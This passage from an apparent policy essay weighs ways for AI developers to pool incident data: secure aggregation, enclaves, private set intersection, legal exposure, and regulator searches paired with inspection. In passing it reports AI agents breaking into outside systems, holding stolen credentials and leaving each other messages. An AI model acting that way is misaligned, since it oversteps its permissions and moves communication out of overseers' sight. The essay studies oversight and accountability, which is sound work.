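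The barriers from reputation and competition law depend on group size in the same way. A company can admit to an incident in a pool of 500 without drawing particular suspicion, which is much harder in a pool of six. American competition authorities once published a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and costs in health care. They would not normally challenge a survey if an outside party ran it, the data was more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and none of them supplied more than 25 per cent of it. Six frontier developers would meet the five-contributor minimum, but a developer with five of the 12 break-ins would account for 42 per cent of the total, which is over the 25 per cent limit.

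The authorities withdrew that guidance in 2023, and incident counts are less sensitive than prices, so this is only a rough guide to what a pool should look like. Pooling also doesn't help when one company tells another about a named, unreleased model, which is the kind of exchange that most worries competition lawyers in AI.

### One failure has no average

Suppose five companies each have an incident. At one, an update switched off a filter. At another, a tester gave a fictional target the name of a real domain. Nobody can add up or average causes like these, and the explanation of a single case is often what other companies need most.

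Companies could agree on a list of causes and count how often each occurs. If four incidents in ten followed a software update, they would all have good reason to test their filters after updating. But the travel company's account of its disabled email filter would be reduced to one case under "software update". A description detailed enough to be useful will often identify the company and could lead its customers to sue.

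Pooled queries also find only what somebody thought to ask about. The FAA had records of wrong-runway take-offs before the 2006 crash in Kentucky, but it did not know to look for them until after the crash.

Local computation is more useful once somebody has explained the first case openly. When OpenAI's staff saw in late May that agents were leaving each other messages, they could have described the pattern to the other developers. Each developer could then have searched its own logs for the pattern and reported only whether it had found it. These searches would have made OpenAI's account far more useful, but they would not have replaced it.

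### Court orders and unread logs

A court can order a company to produce records that never left its own computers. Only a legal privilege or a safe harbour could prevent this, and running the computation locally creates neither.

Joining a pool can even increase the legal risk. To answer "How many of your agents broke into outside systems last year?", a company has to go through its logs, decide which events qualify and count them. This leaves a list, drawn up by the company's own staff, of the events they considered break-ins. A plaintiff's lawyer could seek that list instead of having to search thousands of transcripts. A cautious company lawyer might well advise against taking part for this reason alone, unless a law protected the list.

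Enclaves are slightly different because they can erase what happened inside them, as the one in OpenMined's 2024 pilot did. If a test showed that a model was dangerous and the model later harmed someone, the victim might find only the score, without the answers behind it. Erasure reduces the developer's legal risk by destroying evidence, which is a poor reason to prefer an enclave. The developer and the tester could agree in advance to keep an encrypted copy that a court could open.

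Any system of counting misses incidents that nobody has noticed. If Anthropic had joined a pool in June 2026, a month before its review of past test runs, it would presumably have entered zero in good faith for the three break-ins that the review found. With secure aggregation, nobody could have seen that the zero came from a company that had not yet reviewed its runs.

Searching works better than counting here. A pool could send every member the same detection program to run over all their logs, instead of asking them what they already know. Companies could also use private set intersection, a method that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. The EDPS and the Spanish authority mention it as a way to compare training data, but it might also have helped after the July attack. Using it to compare Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials with those in the agents'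 files would have revealed only the matches. This would have worked only if OpenAI had already collected the credentials from those files, and OpenAI seems to have found them only after its alert of 19 July.

### Definitions, formats and staff time

A pool has to define what it counts, which helps its members compare their figures. But that definition doesn't settle what the law requires. California's deception clause applies when an event shows "materially increased" risk, and a company can't determine by computation how large an increase is material.

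Differences in format cause more trouble when the data stays local. An analyst with all the files in one place can notice that one company records dates in local time and another counts each agent as a separate incident. The two data protection authorities point out that with federated learning nobody can compare one participant's data with another's or check the quality of the whole collection. Errors can therefore go unnoticed. The organisers found the wrong tumour labels only because some hospitals later shared them.

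Local computation also needs more staff. Each participant has to install the software, convert its records, read the code that outsiders want to run and approve the results. Sending a file is quicker once the lawyers have agreed to it. Some of this work only has to be done once, and a hospital that avoids months of negotiation over its scans may save time overall. But small companies have fewer people to spare, so a pool that depends on this work could lack the members it needs to grow.

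### Privacy technology as a way round the regulator

A more basic objection is that companies could use these tools to keep regulators away from their data. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that people can design technology to reduce the burden of complying with the law. His main example was file-sharing networks, whose design made copyright hard to enforce.

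Yew and Judge argue that encryption, federated learning and artificially generated training data can work in a similar way. Data protection laws mostly apply to those who collect, hold or process personal data. If the computing happens on other people's devices, a company can argue that it never handled the data, though it still benefits from the result. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard used private set intersection to find out whether people who had seen an advert online later bought something in a shop. Google said the encryption kept each company from seeing the other's personal data, but Google still gained a detailed view of how well its adverts worked.

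Their most relevant example is from 2021, when Google asked the lawmakers drafting the EU's AI Act to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies. Google argued that a company using federated learning has no direct contact with the dataset, so it could not always "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" or give authorities direct access to the data. A developer could similarly tell a regulator that its incident logs sit in a system that allows only approved queries, and that opening them would defeat the system's purpose.

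Encryption can reduce a company's legal duties in another way. Yew and Judge note that a messaging service saves the cost of answering official requests for users' messages if it can't read them. An enclave that deletes every transcript of a safety test could similarly save the cost of answering official requests for those transcripts.

They also worry about voluntary evaluations. Companies say the science of testing AI is too young for strict laws, and offer voluntary testing in the meantime. If a government institute takes part but often keeps the results private, as the UK's AISI does, its role may shift from making AI safe to reassuring the public. Tests in enclaves could worsen this problem by making it easier to run official evaluations that outsiders can't examine.

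The evidence for this is mixed. Yew and Judge rely mainly on companies' public statements and incentives, which show that a company could use the tools in this way and that at least one has made the argument, but not that the argument succeeded. They acknowledge that the final AI Act contains no explicit exemption for privacy-enhancing technologies, although its requirement to summarise datasets makes allowances for trade secrets. They also say that the technologies may well provide the protection companies claim.

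### Searches alongside inspection

The best reply is that regulators can have both. A law could let a regulator run searches on a developer's logs where they are, and also give it the right to open any of them. It might work as follows:

1. The law requires the developer to keep its logs for a set period. Every day, the developer sends the regulator a fingerprint of that day's logs, so that later changes or deletions would show.
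2. The regulator writes a program that looks for signs of a break-in, and the developer runs it on all its logs.
3. Inspectors read the flagged records on the developer's premises, along with a random sample of the others.
4. The regulator publishes totals and general lessons, and the logs stay where they are.

Searches and inspections make up for each other's weaknesses. Incidents were so rare in Anthropic's July review that inspectors who picked test runs at random would need to read about 70,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. A search could narrow this down to a few hundred suspicious runs. But a regulator that saw only the result of the search could not tell whether the developer had left out a contractor's logs or run the program on half of its servers. The right to inspect lets the regulator check. (The daily fingerprints help only with logs that exist, since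 a developer can't send the fingerprint of something it never recorded.)

Aviation offers some support for this view. American airlines pool safety data that FAA inspectors may not use, but the airlines must still report accidents, and the inspectors still visit them. An AI regulator could accept a similar limit on a voluntary pool as long as its inspectors could still use their own powers to demand the same logs from the developer.

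Giving a regulator inspection rights could change whether a summary is anonymous under European privacy law. Under the EDPB's draft, legal access to further information counts as a likely means of identifying people. A summary that is anonymous for a university might therefore be personal data for a regulator that can order the developer to hand over the underlying log. Regulators routinely handle personal data, so this need not stop them from using the summary, but the developer could not promise its customers that the summary is anonymous for everyone.

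The reply is weaker where no regulator has the power to inspect. NIST's AI centre, for example, depends on developers' cooperation. A remote search would give it more than it has now, but a developer could also cite such searches as a reason for Congress not to pass a stronger law.
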